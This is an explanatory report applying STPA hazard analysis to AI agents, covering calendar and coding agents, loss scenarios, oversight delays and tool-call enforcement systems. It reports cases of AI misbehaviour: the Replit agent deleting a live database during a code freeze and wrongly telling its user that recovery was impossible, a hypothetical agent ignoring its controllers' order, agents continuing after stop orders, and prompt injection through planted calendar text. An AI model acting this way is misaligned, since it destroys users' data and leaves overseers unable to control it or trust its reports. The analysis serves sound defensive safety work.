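The difficulty arises because `send_email` both tells Bob the new time and lets the agent write any other text. The deployer could split it into two actions, so that neither has a context in which sending and withholding are both hazardous. One action would announce a move and contain only the meeting's title and its old and new times. Bob may see all of these because he is attending, so contexts 1 to 4 can't arise. The other action would send any other message. Attendees wouldn't depend on it for the new time, so the agent could safely withhold it whenever there is doubt about the content.

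The agent can also ask the user whether Bob may see the details. If the user agrees, Bob becomes entitled to them and context 4 becomes context 2, where the agent should send the email. Doshi and colleagues allow for this kind of confirmation. However, Bob's notice has to wait for the answer, which could be delayed if the user is at the clinic.

A blanket ban works less well. Doshi and colleagues mention a conservative policy that blocks `send_email` after the agent has called `list_events`, to keep private details out of emails. But the agent presumably has to read the calendar to find a clash. The policy would then block every notice, including the harmless ones in contexts 6 and 8, and attendees would have the wrong time whenever a meeting moved.

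Some systems can't be redesigned so conveniently. Thomas applied his method to a valve in a nuclear power plant that isolates a steam generator from the rest of the steam system. Operators need to close it after certain leaks, but closing it also removes a way of cooling the reactor. Four variables gave 16 contexts, and in seven of them both closing the valve and leaving it open were hazardous. All seven combined a leak or rupture with inadequate backup cooling. After consulting nuclear engineers and regulators, Thomas reported that earlier safety analyses might not have considered these cases for the valve. He provisionally chose the lesser hazard in each, leaving the valve open in one context and closing it in six. Existing controllers did not account for the state of the backup cooling and might close the valve after any rupture.

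The method guarantees only that the analyst considers every combination of the chosen variables. *FSTPA-I*, which presents a competing formal approach, criticises the only earlier formalisation it identifies for listing potentially hazardous conditions but leaving an engineer to decide which are hazards. Thomas's method does work this way. The competing approach checks each condition against constraints on the system, so the engineer doesn't have to make that judgement in the table. Somebody still has to make it earlier, when writing the constraints, which for a calendar would have to define who is entitled to know what. The judgement may be easier to review at that stage.

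A context table also shows what a controller needs to know. Thomas points out that a controller can't avoid a hazardous context unless its process model includes the variables that define that context. The calendar agent can keep track of which notices it has sent, as long as that record stays in its working text. But none of its three tools is designed to provide information about who may know about a medical appointment, so the agent has to guess. A deployer can see this from the table before anything goes wrong.

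### The unsafe actions of a coding agent

Carlucci and colleagues filled in a table of the four types of unsafe control action for the coding agent in their generic AI company. Its 22 entries cover seven control actions: three by the software engineer (11 entries), two by the oversight team (five) and two by the agent (six).

The agent's six entries bear most directly on its authority, but some help to limit it more than others. One entry, that the agent writes code after the engineer has cancelled the task or told it to stop, has a clear context that ordinary software could check. In another, "Executes shell commands that exceed scope of assigned task", the context restates the problem, because the deployer was hoping to find out what that scope should be. A third, "Writes code containing security vulnerabilities, backdoors, or other harmful content", describes something the agent should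 avoid but gives no context beyond the code itself.

The links to hazards are worth checking because they are supposed to explain why each entry is in the table. Some are clear. If the engineer fails to change permissions that exceed what the task requires, the agent has excessive permissions, one of the eight listed hazards. Others are hard to follow. In the entry "Provides Kill Instance when model is operating normally", an engineer stops a model that is working properly. Carlucci and colleagues link this to safeguards that don't match the model's capabilities and to a task that exceeds what the model has been validated for, but stopping a working model doesn't weaken its safeguards or make its task harder.

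The constraint that Carlucci and colleagues derive from this hazard requires safeguards to "match or exceed" the model's capabilities. If a needless stop shows that the safeguards are too strict, they still satisfy this constraint, although one could call that strictness a kind of mismatch.

Nine of the 22 entries list the same two hazards and no others. All nine involve a needless or premature intervention, or an agent that fails to do useful work. The main harm in most of these cases is probably lost work, which none of the eight hazards describes. Leveson and Thomas advise that an entry with no matching hazard may mean that one is missing from the list. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) includes lost research productivity among an AI company's losses, and such entries could be traced to that loss. The omission matters because a deployer who never counts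 the work lost by stopping an agent will tend to set the limits of its authority too tight.

One of the nine entries also lacks a link that it should have. It describes an engineer changing the model's permissions when they are already appropriate. Widening them would make them excessive, but the entry doesn't link to that hazard. Treating "widen permissions" and "narrow permissions" as separate actions would have exposed the omission. The links are valuable partly because they let an outsider find mistakes like these.

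### Whether duration applies to agents

The table's last column, for actions that stop too soon or continue too long, has a dash in all seven rows, with no explanation. A dash might mean that duration doesn't apply or that nobody found an example. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* describes a tool that requires every cell to contain either an unsafe action or a reason why the type doesn't apply. Writing the reason takes little effort, and a reviewer can then challenge it.

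Leveson and Thomas apply the duration type only to continuous actions, such as holding down a brake. If the controller instead sends separate commands to start and stop braking, neither command has a duration, so the analyst looks for a stop command that comes too early or too late and finds the same problems. Most tool calls are also single commands, so an analyst could reasonably leave the duration column empty for them, but only if the analysis includes the matching stop commands, which analyses of agents often omit.

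Standing credentials are the most familiar case. An agent's access to an account can continue until somebody withdraws it, perhaps long after the task is over. Mylius puts this in the duration column, with an agent that "maintains data access longer than necessary for task completion". Carlucci and colleagues leave their duration cell empty, but this leaves out little here because they cover much the same problem in entries about an engineer who fails to change excessive permissions or changes them only after the task is finished. Placing the problem with the engineer is also safer, because it doesn't rely on the agent to give up access it no longer needs.

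Background jobs are a more serious gap. A shell command can start a program that keeps running after the command has returned, such as a script that copies files to another server every hour. The script may continue even after the engineer cancels the task or stops the agent. Stopping too soon can be just as bad, for example if the agent interrupts a database conversion when half the records are in the new format. Carlucci and colleagues have no entry for either problem. Their row for shell commands has a dash under both timing and duration, and it doesn't separate starting a job from stopping one. An analyst could fix this by filling in the duration cell or by listing "start job" and "stop job" as two control actions.

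Notifications that stop halfway are harder to classify. Suppose the calendar agent moves a meeting with six attendees from noon to three o'clock, emails three of them and then hits an error. Each email is a single action with no duration, and the three missing ones already count as withheld. But classifying each email separately misses the effect of notifying only some of the group. If nobody had received the notice, all six would have arrived at noon and could have held the meeting without the user. With half of them informed, three arrive at noon and three at three o'clock, and the meeting may not happen. An analyst who treats "notify all attendees" as one continuous action will find this problem under duration. An analyst who works email by email needs a fourth variable in the context table, for whether the other attendees have received their notice, which doubles the contexts from eight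 to sixteen.

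## Loss scenarios: why a controller acts unsafely

The table of unsafe control actions shows when the calendar agent should and shouldn't act, but not why it might get this wrong. A deployer needs to know why, because one mistake can have several causes, and each needs a different remedy. If Bob turns up at noon for a meeting that has moved to three o'clock, the agent may never have told him, or its email to him may have bounced. In the fourth step of STPA, the analyst writes out these possible causes as loss scenarios.

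### Four places where control can break down

This step used to feel ad hoc compared with the strict format for unsafe control actions, and beginners could get stuck. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2024) sets out four classes of scenario, one for each part of the control loop: the controller's decision, the feedback it receives, the path its commands take, and the process it controls. The table below applies them to one unsafe control action, in which the agent does not notify Bob after moving his meeting.

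| Class | What goes wrong | Calendar agent |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | The feedback is correct, but the controller still withholds the action | The calendar confirms the move, and the agent finishes without emailing Bob |
| Feedback | The feedback doesn't show that the action is needed | The calendar saves the move but reports an error, so the agent concludes that there is nothing to announce |
| Control path | The controller gives the action, but it doesn't reach the process | The agent emails Bob at an old address, and the message bounces |
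| Process | The action arrives, but the process doesn't respond as expected | The email reaches Bob's inbox, and he goes to the meeting at noon without reading it |

A rule that forces a notice after every successful move would address the decision scenario. It wouldn't help if the email bounces or Bob doesn't read it. It might not help in the feedback scenario either, because the false error message that misleads the agent would also keep the rule from triggering.

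When the unsafe action is one that the controller gives, the analyst instead assumes, for the control path and the process, that the controller correctly withheld it, and asks how the same harm could still happen. Suppose the calendar agent writes Bob a harmless notice that doesn't mention the medical appointment. The calendar service might send its own automatic update containing the private details, which is a control-path scenario. Or Bob might receive no such update but see the appointment's title on the user's shared calendar, which is a process scenario. A deployer who checked only the agent's emails would miss both.

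Each scenario then needs a cause. For a decision scenario, Thomas suggests looking at the controller's responsibilities, its decision rule, its beliefs, how it interprets what it receives, its current mode, and any other inputs. The calendar agent might have instructions to resolve clashes but none to inform anyone. It might take Bob's old "accepted" reply to mean that he knows the new time. Thomas warns that naming a false belief is usually not enough, because the designer can't prevent the belief without knowing where it came from. He also asks for causes that involve no failure, since analysts easily overlook them.

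The Mars Polar Lander shows the value of going through every class. An investigator would naturally start with feedback, because the landing sensors gave a false signal. Thomas also asks what would happen if the sensors correctly showed the craft in the air and the software cut the engines anyway. Preventing that requires software that cuts the engines only if the landing signal is active at that moment. According to Thomas, the real software lacked this requirement, and the safety assessors, who were looking for component failures, had overlooked it.

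Thomas lists 14 evaluations in fields from nuclear power to car software and reports that the new process found overlooked scenarios every time. He developed the process himself, and a second analysis with almost any method might find new scenarios, so this is only moderate evidence that the four classes were the reason. He acknowledges that the extra rules take longer to teach.

### When the controller is a language model

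An analyst can tell whether a false belief or a faulty rule led a conventional controller to act unsafely, but this is much harder with a language model.

Thomas's quickest way to find causes is to ask the system's experts why the controller would make a certain decision. In one real project, this took under 15 minutes. The engineers who built a language model can't answer from its design, because nobody can read its decision rule. Bellay and colleagues point out that agents struggle to diagnose or describe their own actions, so asking the agent isn't a reliable substitute. They also warn that a small change in the input can greatly change behaviour, so a test with one meeting title is weak evidence of how the agent will handle another.

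The agent's beliefs about the calendar can also go out of date within its working text. If the agent lists the day's events at 9:00 and moves a meeting at 9:20, it is relying on a 20-minute-old list that looks just as valid as a new one. An analyst should therefore check what enters the working text, how long it stays there and what can displace it.

Tool output can also change an agent's beliefs and its decision rule at once. In an example from *ToolSafe* (2026), a paper on safeguards for tool calls, a user asks for a summary of one day's appointments. The calendar tool returns the appointments along with a planted instruction to send an email before answering, and the agent next calls `send_email`. The appointments could all be accurate, so this isn't simply a case of wrong feedback.

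Thomas's scheme can accommodate this, because a decision scenario assumes only that one relevant input is correct and allows other inputs to conflict with it. The analyst records the planted message as the input that explains the decision, then treats its source as a feedback problem. For the calendar agent, this means that anyone who can send the user a meeting invitation may be able to add text to the agent's input.

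### Causes around the human's loop

The calendar agent is also a process that people control. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) models a person as the controller and an AI as part of the controlled process. For each part of the control loop, it lists ways features of AI could cause a loss of control.

People's rules for intervening can be missing or too vague. Sound rules can also lapse. An organisation may have no incidents for a while, because of a safeguard or only by luck, and so decide to drop the safeguard. Sometimes people see that they should switch a system off but don't, because their business has come to depend on it. If the AI acts faster than people can react, they have to predict what it will do, and they will probably predict badly.

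The people controlling an AI may have a wrong process model of it. They may underestimate its abilities and give it safeguards designed for a weaker system, or overestimate them and give it work it can't do. They may also be wrong about what training taught it to pursue, or not notice that conditions have drifted from those in which it was tested.

In the controlled process, the main concern is that the AI receives an order and doesn't carry it out. Its goals may differ from the intended ones, it may rank them differently, or it may understand the situation better than its controllers do. In the paper's worked example, an intelligence agency uses an AI agent to flag bomb threats in chat messages. The human controllers order it to flag every use of a certain term, and the agent ignores the order because the false alarms would overwhelm the staff. If the controllers then force the change through,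 they increase the danger. This is an argument against treating every refusal as a fault. But the controllers can't tell from the refusal alone whether the agent is right, which is a good reason to have it report the conflict and wait for an answer.

The connections between person and AI can also fail through ordinary transmission errors or delays. In the same example, testing and approving an update to the monitoring settings takes time, during which the people under surveillance change their coded language.

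The people who found the framework straightforward to apply had also designed it, and the surveillance case is hypothetical. Some entries are also too general to help. In the table for the surveillance case, the column for the AI characteristics behind each cause lists "Human error" more than once, which isn't a characteristic of AI and doesn't tell a designer what to change.

### Borrowing from human error

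Bellay and colleagues match the "dirty dozen", a well-known list of twelve causes of human error in aviation safety, to weaknesses in AI agents. The table below gives five of the pairs and an example of how each might affect the calendar agent.

| Human cause | Counterpart in an agent | Possible effect on the calendar agent |
|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | The task needs more context than the agent can process | It loses track of which attendees it has notified |
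| Stress | Conditions change faster than the agent can respond | Attendees keep editing their events while it looks for a free slot |
| Complacency | The agent relies on its training over new information | It assumes a usual lunch hour that the calendar contradicts |
| Pressure | The agent puts speed ahead of accuracy | It moves a meeting without checking the list again |
| Norms | Habits learned in training conflict with policy | It gives a reason for moving the meeting because that is polite |

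The last row plausibly explains the leaked medical appointment. People usually say why they are moving a meeting, and a model trained on their writing may well do the same.

Bellay and colleagues distinguish two responses to human error. The first is to treat the individual as the problem and prescribe training or discipline, which for an agent mostly means changing the model. The second is to accept that errors will happen and redesign the system around the individual. They want more use of the second approach for agents. To deal with "fatigue", for example, a designer could pass data-heavy subtasks to separate agents that report back to a coordinating one, so that no single agent has to hold all the data.

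The comparison is useful for prompting ideas, but some of the matches are loose. For example, "lack of assertiveness" corresponds to irrelevant output in the paper's table but to losing track of instructions in its text. The paper also gives no figures for how often each weakness occurs, so a deployer can't use it to decide which to address first.

### Finding scenarios by experiment

If nobody can read a controller's decision rule, an analyst can vary the conditions and observe where its behaviour becomes unsafe. *RL-STPA* (2026) does this with a simulated delivery drone, flown by a neural network that learned by trial and error over 20 million time steps. The paper divides the mission into flying to the area, avoiding obstacles and landing, and reports results for obstacle avoidance. The drone started on one side of a tree and had to reach a point on the other, with 20 runs in each condition.

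| Condition | Success rate |
|---|---|
| One tree, no wind | 100% |
| One tree, wind of 2.25 metres per second | 100% |
| One tree, wind of 4.5 metres per second | 95% |
| One tree, wind of 9 metres per second | 55% |
| One tree, wind of 18 metres per second | 40% |
| Three trees, no wind | 90% |

The researchers concluded that the drone was safe to deploy in winds up to 4.5 metres per second and around obstacles that don't vary in size, which amounts to a limit on its authority.

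The evidence for that limit is weak. A 95 percent success rate means one failure in 20 runs, so the true success rate could be as low as about 75 percent. The conclusion also conflicts with the study's own definition of a hazard, which is coming within 0.25 metres of an obstacle. The drone did this even with one tree and no wind, but the runs counted as successes because it didn't crash.

The experiment shows where the drone fails but only partly explains why. The flight paths suggest the drone steered away too weakly in some runs and too strongly in others. The researchers acknowledge that they can identify correlations but not what the network is responding to. They added training in stronger winds and a penalty for flying too close, but didn't report whether these changes worked.

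A deployer could test the calendar agent in a similar way, by varying the number of events, the number of attendees and the age of the event list, and recording how often it fails to send a notice. Meeting titles would be harder to test than wind, which is a single number, because titles can differ in many ways and any of these differences might affect the agent's behaviour.

### Scenarios for a coding agent

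Carlucci and colleagues applied Thomas's four classes to the 22 unsafe control actions in their AI company, which gave about 250 scenarios. Language models helped to draft the scenarios and then group them into types. The paper reports approximately 30 types, but its table lists 35: ten about decisions, nine about feedback, seven about control paths and nine about processes.

Two loss scenarios explain how the oversight team might stop a harmful agent too late. In "procedural delay", the team knows that it should act, but the company's approval process takes too long. The company would fix this by letting someone on duty stop the agent without approval. Faster alerts would do little good if three managers still had to agree. In late feedback, the warning exists but gets stuck or lost before it reaches the team, so the company would repair the alerts.

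Loss scenarios can also take other forms. An engineer narrows an agent's permissions, but a credential issued earlier still works. A stop command interrupts a job after it has deleted the old data but before it has written the new data. An agent carries on after an order to stop because its training has given it such a strong tendency to finish tasks.

Only 13 of the 35 types trace to unsafe actions by the agent itself, while more concern the people supervising it. None of the 13 concerns the control path, so no type covers a correct command from the agent that is then carried out wrongly, such as a database update that fails halfway. The original 250 scenarios covered all four classes for every unsafe action, so grouping them into types may have lost these cases. The entry on shell commands that exceed the agent's task matters most for its authority, but it is linked to only two types, a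 misunderstanding of the task's scope and information taken from the wrong source or context.

### How delay limits authority

Delay appears in several of these scenarios, and simple arithmetic shows why it matters. If an agent takes *r* actions per minute and a person needs *T* minutes to find out and intervene, the number of actions it can take in the meantime is

N = r × T

Carlucci and colleagues put the delay between the end of an agent's session and human review at about 30 minutes. An agent that takes four actions a minute can take 120 more in that time. The delay is longer for actions early in a long session, because the 30 minutes start only when the session ends. A reviewer sees the first action of a two-hour session 150 minutes after it happened. If the agent went straight on to other work when the session ended, it could have taken 600 actions by then, and ten such agents running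 at once could have taken 6,000.

These figures apply only when a person reviews the case. In the arrangement that Carlucci and colleagues describe, automated monitors pass only tens of cases a week to human reviewers. The 30 minutes applies to those cases, and no person checks most of the rest through this channel.

*T* has several parts, and shortening one of them may not be enough. Suppose an alert takes 10 minutes to arrive, approval takes 15 and shutting the agent down takes 5. Even if the alert were instant, the agent could still take 80 actions in the remaining 20 minutes. To limit it to ten actions, the company would have to cut the original 30-minute delay to two and a half minutes, or keep that delay and slow the agent to one action every three minutes.

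The acceptable number of unreviewed actions depends on what they do. If 95 percent of the 120 actions only read files or make changes that are easy to undo, the other six could do lasting damage. Even one unreviewed action is too many if it deletes a customer database. Review after the fact can't protect against actions that do serious and irreversible harm before the review is finished, so the agent shouldn't have authority to take such actions alone.

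Carlucci and colleagues list this problem as a hazard, but the constraint they derive from it needs rewording. It requires the delay in oversight to be "shorter than the AI system's operational velocity", which compares a length of time with a speed. A testable version would require that a person can intervene before the damage becomes irreversible.

### An agent that deleted a live database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was testing Replit's AI coding agent and posting about it. Although he had put a freeze on all changes, the agent deleted his live database, which held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, as Fortune (2025) reports from his posts. SFist (2025) describes screenshots in which the agent wrote that it had "panicked" and had disregarded an order to show all proposed changes before making them. Any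 explanation has to be partly inference, because the posts and screenshots are not a full log of the agent's tool calls.

The first loop to examine is between the agent and the database. The unsafe control action was deleting live data during a freeze. The database received the command and executed it, so neither the control path nor the process was at fault. This leaves the agent's decision or its feedback. The agent had received the order not to change anything. Either the order was still in the working text and the agent acted against it, or it had dropped out, as Summer Yue's instruction did. Misleading information about the database's contents could also have contributed. The agent's statement that it "panicked" doesn't establish the cause, because a model can produce a plausible account of its behaviour without access to what actually caused it.

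The loop between Lemkin and the agent went wrong in a different way. The agent received his freeze, but this control action didn't have the expected effect, which makes it a process scenario. Lemkin also had accurate feedback that this could happen. Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company's Live Database* reproduces a post in which he wrote that he had been excited to get back to work with Replit "despite it constantly ignoring code freezes". That feedback was reason to withdraw the agent's access to live data, a control action that nobody took.

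The analyst then asks why that seemed reasonable at the time. The same post shows that Lemkin was pleased with the pages he and the agent had rewritten that day, which partly explains it. He may also have had no simple way to let the agent work on the software without giving it access to the live data.

The recovery involved a third control action, restoring the database. The agent told Lemkin that this was impossible, but The Stack points out that Replit's documentation described a rollback feature that covered database changes. According to the engineer Vanlightly, Lemkin eventually tried the rollback and got his data back. Lemkin was relying on the agent that had done the damage to tell him whether he could undo it, so this was very nearly a feedback scenario that ended in permanent loss.

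Replit's chief executive apologised, and Geeks Around Globe lists separating databases among the fixes that followed. If the agent can reach only a test copy, it can't delete the live data, whichever explanation of its decision is correct.

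## Safety constraints: turning unsafe actions into enforced limits

A deployer can find limits like Replit's separate databases without waiting for an accident. Inverting each hazard or unsafe control action gives a safety constraint, which states what must hold. Finding software that enforces a constraint is harder than writing one, and for some constraints no reliable check exists.

Each constraint inverts an unsafe action and keeps its context, so a vague context produces a useless constraint. The constraint's form depends on the type of unsafe action, as these examples for the calendar agent show.

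| Type | Unsafe control action | Safety constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Given | The agent moves a meeting when someone it needs is busy at the new time | The agent must not move a meeting to a time when someone it needs is busy |
| Withheld | The agent sends an attendee no notice when a meeting has moved | The agent must notify every attendee of a moved meeting |
| Mistimed | The agent announces a new time before the calendar has saved it | The agent must wait for the calendar to save a new time before announcing it |
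| Wrong duration | The agent stops a round of emails when only some attendees have had theirs | Once the agent has notified one attendee, it must notify the rest |

Two of the four constraints require the agent to act, which a list of banned actions can't express. Inverting unsafe actions into constraints also doesn't resolve conflicts between them. Where the calendar agent's context table marks both sending and withholding a draft as hazardous, the agent can't satisfy both resulting constraints, so the analyst has to redesign the action.

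### Prevent, correct, recover

Carlucci and colleagues write three constraints for each of the eight hazards in their AI company. The first rules the hazard out. The second applies if the hazard occurs anyway, and requires the system to detect it and return to a safe state. The third applies once losses have followed, and requires repair. For the hazard that an AI system has more permissions than its task requires, the three levels are:

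- **Prevent:** The company restricts the system's permissions to the minimum for its current task and keeps managing them until the task ends.
- **Detect and correct:** If the system has excess permissions, the company detects the mismatch and revokes them before the system can use them.
- **Recover:** If the system has used excess permissions and caused losses, the company finds the unauthorised actions, cuts the permissions back to the minimum and undoes the changes. This includes revoking credentials the system derived, removing accounts it created and restoring settings it altered.

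Prevention, correction and recovery each need their own control actions and feedback. Suppose a coding agent assigned to fix a web page still has write access to a customer database from its previous job. Preventing this requires a credential that expires when the job ends. Correcting it requires a check that compares the agent's current permissions with its current task. Recovering from any damage requires a log of what the agent did and a backup from before it acted. A company that specifies only prevention may discover after an accident that it kept no log.

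A weekly review of permissions would nearly always come too late to meet the second level, because an agent that takes four actions a minute could use an excess permission within 15 seconds. A check on every tool call would be fast enough, but the company also has to cancel credentials it has already issued. The first and second levels both assume that somebody knows the minimum permissions a task needs, which depends on how well someone has described the task.

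Recovery works better for some hazards than others. The calendar agent can undo a double booking in seconds, so detecting it promptly may be enough. A leak can't be undone once Bob has read about a medical appointment, so a deployer with limited time should put the strongest preventive checks on leaks.

### Constraints, instructions and permissions

A safety constraint is a condition on the whole system, and designers can try to make it hold in several ways. An instruction in the prompt is one of the weakest, because it works only if the model still has the text in its context and follows it. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026), agents that had the rules only in their prompts violated enforceable requirements in 20 to 78 percent of tasks across three benchmarks. On one of those benchmarks, replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 cut the share of runs with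 a violation from 52 to 20 percent. Newer models may do better still, but a hospital that can't accept even one leaked patient database needs a way to rule out the leak.

A static permission is more dependable because software outside the model enforces it, but it ignores context. Calendar permissions can allow or block the agent's changes to events, but they can't block a change only when attendees are already on their way. To enforce a constraint like that, a program has to intercept each tool call and check the context before the call runs.

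### From losses to specifications

Doshi and colleagues work through how to get from the calendar agent's losses to rules that such a program could check. For each loss, they ask which behaviour could lead to it and whether it is worth addressing. For leaked private information and late notice, this gives two requirements:

- A notification contains only the event's essential details (time, location, title and description). It leaves out private information, such as a personal reason for the change, unless the user explicitly authorises it.
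- Whenever the agent updates an event, it promptly notifies all the other attendees.

A model can try to follow these requirements, but a program can't verify them, because "private" and "promptly" have no exact meaning. Doshi and colleagues therefore rewrite them as two specifications:

- **Information flow:** An event's details are private to anyone who isn't attending it. Information derived from private information is at least as private. Users may confirm what is private. No `send_email` call may include data that is private to its recipient.
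- **Order of tool calls:** One `send_email` to every attendee must directly follow each `update_event`.

The first specification protects the medical appointment without requiring a judgement about which topics are sensitive. Bob isn't attending the appointment, so all its details must be kept from him, even if the agent paraphrases them.

The second matches its requirement less closely. It applies to every call to `update_event`, so the agent would have to announce a change even if the calendar failed to save it. The agent would also have to email everyone after correcting a spelling mistake in a description.

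Doshi and colleagues go from losses to requirements without checking the agent's control actions against the four types of unsafe action. As a result, the first specification covers only `send_email`, and the agent could still use `update_event` to reveal the appointment in the description of Bob's meeting. An analyst who took the control actions one by one would probably have caught this. Neither specification stops the agent from moving a meeting to a time when a key person is busy, or moving it after people have set out. The third step of STPA is designed to find such gaps, though some are to be expected here because the two requirements are only meant as an illustration.

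### Block, require, allow or confirm

Doshi and colleagues sort the enforcement of these specifications into four tiers:

| Tier | Effect | Calendar example |
|---|---|---|
| Block | Software refuses the action | Private data may not go into `send_email` |
| Require | The action must take place | After an update, the agent emails each attendee once |
| Allow | The action goes ahead without a question to the user | The first email to each attendee after an update |
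| Confirm | The user decides | Whether an email may include private information |

One email can fall under several tiers. The agent can notify Bob without asking, because the notification is required, but it may have to ask about a sentence in the message. A deployer can also choose how strict to be. Doshi and colleagues suggest allowing emails that use an approved template, or asking for confirmation only when a recipient is outside the company.

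The "require" tier is the hardest to enforce. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) proves that no program that allows or blocks each action before the action runs can enforce "every pay is eventually followed by a confirm". The program must decide on a payment before anyone can tell whether a confirmation will follow. If it allows the payment and no confirmation comes, the rule is broken and the money has gone, but blocking the payment also stops agents that would have confirmed.

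The same problem applies to moving a meeting and then notifying people. The word "directly" in the specification helps a little, because a program could block every other tool call until the agent has sent the emails. But the agent might stop after the move, and blocking calls can't make it send the emails.

A deployer has three options that would probably be more reliable than telling the model to remember. One is a single tool that moves the meeting and sends the notices, so that the agent can't do one without the other. Another is to hold the move back until the agent has written all the notices, then release everything together. Ray points out that monitors that can buffer actions this way can enforce the payment rule. A third is a rule that acts if the agent hasn't sent the notices. The rule language in *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) supports this, because a rule can run a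 predefined action when the agent tries to finish.

### Labels on tools and data

To enforce the information-flow specification, a program has to know which data are private and which tools send data out. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for describing tools and calling them. MCP has only a few optional annotations for such properties, and it advises software to treat tools as untrusted. Doshi and colleagues propose making labels compulsory, with at least three kinds:

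- what the tool can do, such as read, write or execute
- whether the data are confidential
- whether the tool's output is verified or untrusted

A program could then block data marked "private" from reaching a tool marked "external write". If the label for personal information reads "unsure", the program would ask the user. The scheme depends on being able to trust whoever supplies the labels. Doshi and colleagues think a company can probably trust labels on its own tools, but would need approved vendors or certification for tools from an open market.

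A simple private/public label is too crude for a calendar, because the same meeting is private to some people and not to others. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe a richer label that lists everyone allowed to read a piece of data. When an agent combines two pieces, only people on both lists may read the result. If the agent writes an email after reading about the user's appointment and the meeting with Bob, the label is

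{user} ∩ {user, Bob} = {user}

Bob isn't in the resulting set, so the program blocks an email to him, even a harmless one that gives only the new time. A program can't tell which parts of the input a language model used, so the safe assumption is that everything the model has read affects everything it writes. As a result, an agent that has read the full calendar could email almost no one.

Costa and colleagues built Fides, an agent planner that avoids much of this problem by storing some data in variables and showing the main model only their names. The main model can pass a variable to a tool unread, or have a separate model without tools answer a question about the contents. A yes-or-no answer carries a single bit of information, which a policy may treat as harmless. For example, the calendar agent could check whether two events clash without its main model reading what either is about.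 The use of Fides for privacy is still mostly a design, however. In the published tests, it hid only untrusted data, and the tests left out restricted answers because few of the tasks needed them.

### What the Alloy check established

Doshi and colleagues tested their approach on a model written in Alloy, a language for describing systems in logic. Alloy's analyser searches every case up to a fixed size for violations of a stated rule. The model represents the agent's steps, its tools and the messages between them, with labels for confidentiality and integrity. It defines a leak as private data reaching a tool that isn't authorised to receive it. Safeguards are steps required at certain points, such as user confirmation before data go to an untrusted destination.

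Without the safeguards, the analyser quickly found sequences in which private data ended up in an external email, but it found none once the safeguards were in place. Useful sequences were still possible, such as creating an event, rescheduling it and emailing the participants without a leak. This matters because a policy that blocked everything would also prevent leaks.

The paper concludes that violations "cannot occur with the given tools", which is somewhat stronger than a bounded search can support. The search would miss a leak that needs a longer sequence than the analyser examined. Small cases tend to expose most design mistakes, so the check is still useful evidence about the design. It does not show that the labels are correct, because the model was built on the assumption that they are. If a real calendar marked the appointment "public", the rules would allow the leak even when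 working as designed. The work also did not include a running enforcement program or a study of how users cope with the confirmations.

### Results from running systems

Other groups have built programs that enforce rules on tool calls, but none derived its rules through STPA. Their results show whether enforcement works once the rules exist, and how much it reduces task completion.

Each AgentSpec rule specifies an event that triggers it, a condition to check, and a response. For example, a bank transfer can trigger a rule that checks whether the recipient is a verified family member and, if not, asks the user to confirm. Wang and colleagues report that their rules prevented over 90 percent of unsafe runs by a coding agent. For a simulated household robot, the rules cut the completion rate for hazardous tasks to zero in all ten categories, from as high as 79 percent for breaking and dropping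 things. The robot's success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6 to 54.3 percent.

Wang and colleagues wrote the rules by hand from the benchmarks' descriptions of the risks, so these figures test whether the language can express constraints on known hazards. Rules that a language model wrote for the robot from examples caught about 71 percent of the hazards. The handwritten rules also raised false alarms. They flagged 333 of the coding agent's programs. Wang and colleagues inspected these as a user would and let 58 run because the code could do no harm.

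In Progent, by Shi, He and colleagues (2025), a language model writes rules for each task. The rules list which tools the agent may call and with which arguments, and Progent blocks all other calls. As the agent learns more, the language model can propose changes to the rules. A logic solver checks whether each change would narrow or widen the agent's permissions. Changes that narrow them take effect at once, but changes that widen them need approval, even if a planted message has misled the language model into proposing them.

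Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks in which attackers plant instructions in the data. Progent reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9 to 1.0 percent, and from 70.3 to 3.9 percent on a second benchmark, ASB, while the agent completed about as many tasks as before. In these tests, the researchers automatically approved every change that widened the agent's permissions, to represent a careless user. With careful human review, the rate on AgentDojo fell to zero, and only 6 percent of the proposed changes needed approval. Letting the rules change during a task also gave better security and more completed tasks than fixing them at the start, which is evidence against purely static permissions.

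Progent might not have kept the medical appointment private. One of its example rules lets the agent send any text to a named recipient. A similar rule for the calendar agent would allow an email to Bob, who has to hear about the move, whatever the agent wrote in it.

Fides is designed to address this kind of problem by tracking where the text came from, but it reduces the agent's usefulness more. On AgentDojo, a basic agent allowed 152 successful attacks without policy checks. With the checks on, neither the basic agent nor Fides allowed any. The table gives the percentage of tasks that each completed when nobody was attacking.

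| Type of task | Basic agent, no checks | Basic agent with checks | Fides with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack messaging | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

Hiding data restores much of the task completion lost to the checks, except in travel, where the checks caused no loss and the agent had trouble with the variables. A stronger reasoning model raised Fides's completion rate on travel tasks from 41 to 68 percent. Many of the remaining failures are intentional. Several banking tasks, for example, ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which is also how a planted instruction works.

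The score of zero attacks depends on good labels. Costa and colleagues marked a data field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, and a deployer wouldn't have that information in advance. Even with good labels, Fides can't stop someone from inferring a secret from which tools the agent calls. It doesn't correct bad judgement either. In one banking task, the agent was supposed to change the user's password if it saw a suspicious transaction. It judged a transaction suspicious from the amount alone, without reading the description, and changed the password without breaking any rule.

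*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) argues that comparisons like the one in the table are unfair to enforcement, because they ignore that an agent without checks must in practice ask a person before every consequential action. The paper therefore measures the share of tasks an agent can finish without asking anyone. With OpenAI's o3-mini model on AgentDojo, a basic agent finished 24.3 percent. The same agent with label checks finished 35.5 percent, because it had to ask only about actions that failed a check. Fides reached 50.1 percent, and Prudentia, a version of Fides that plans around the policies, reached 59.1 percent.

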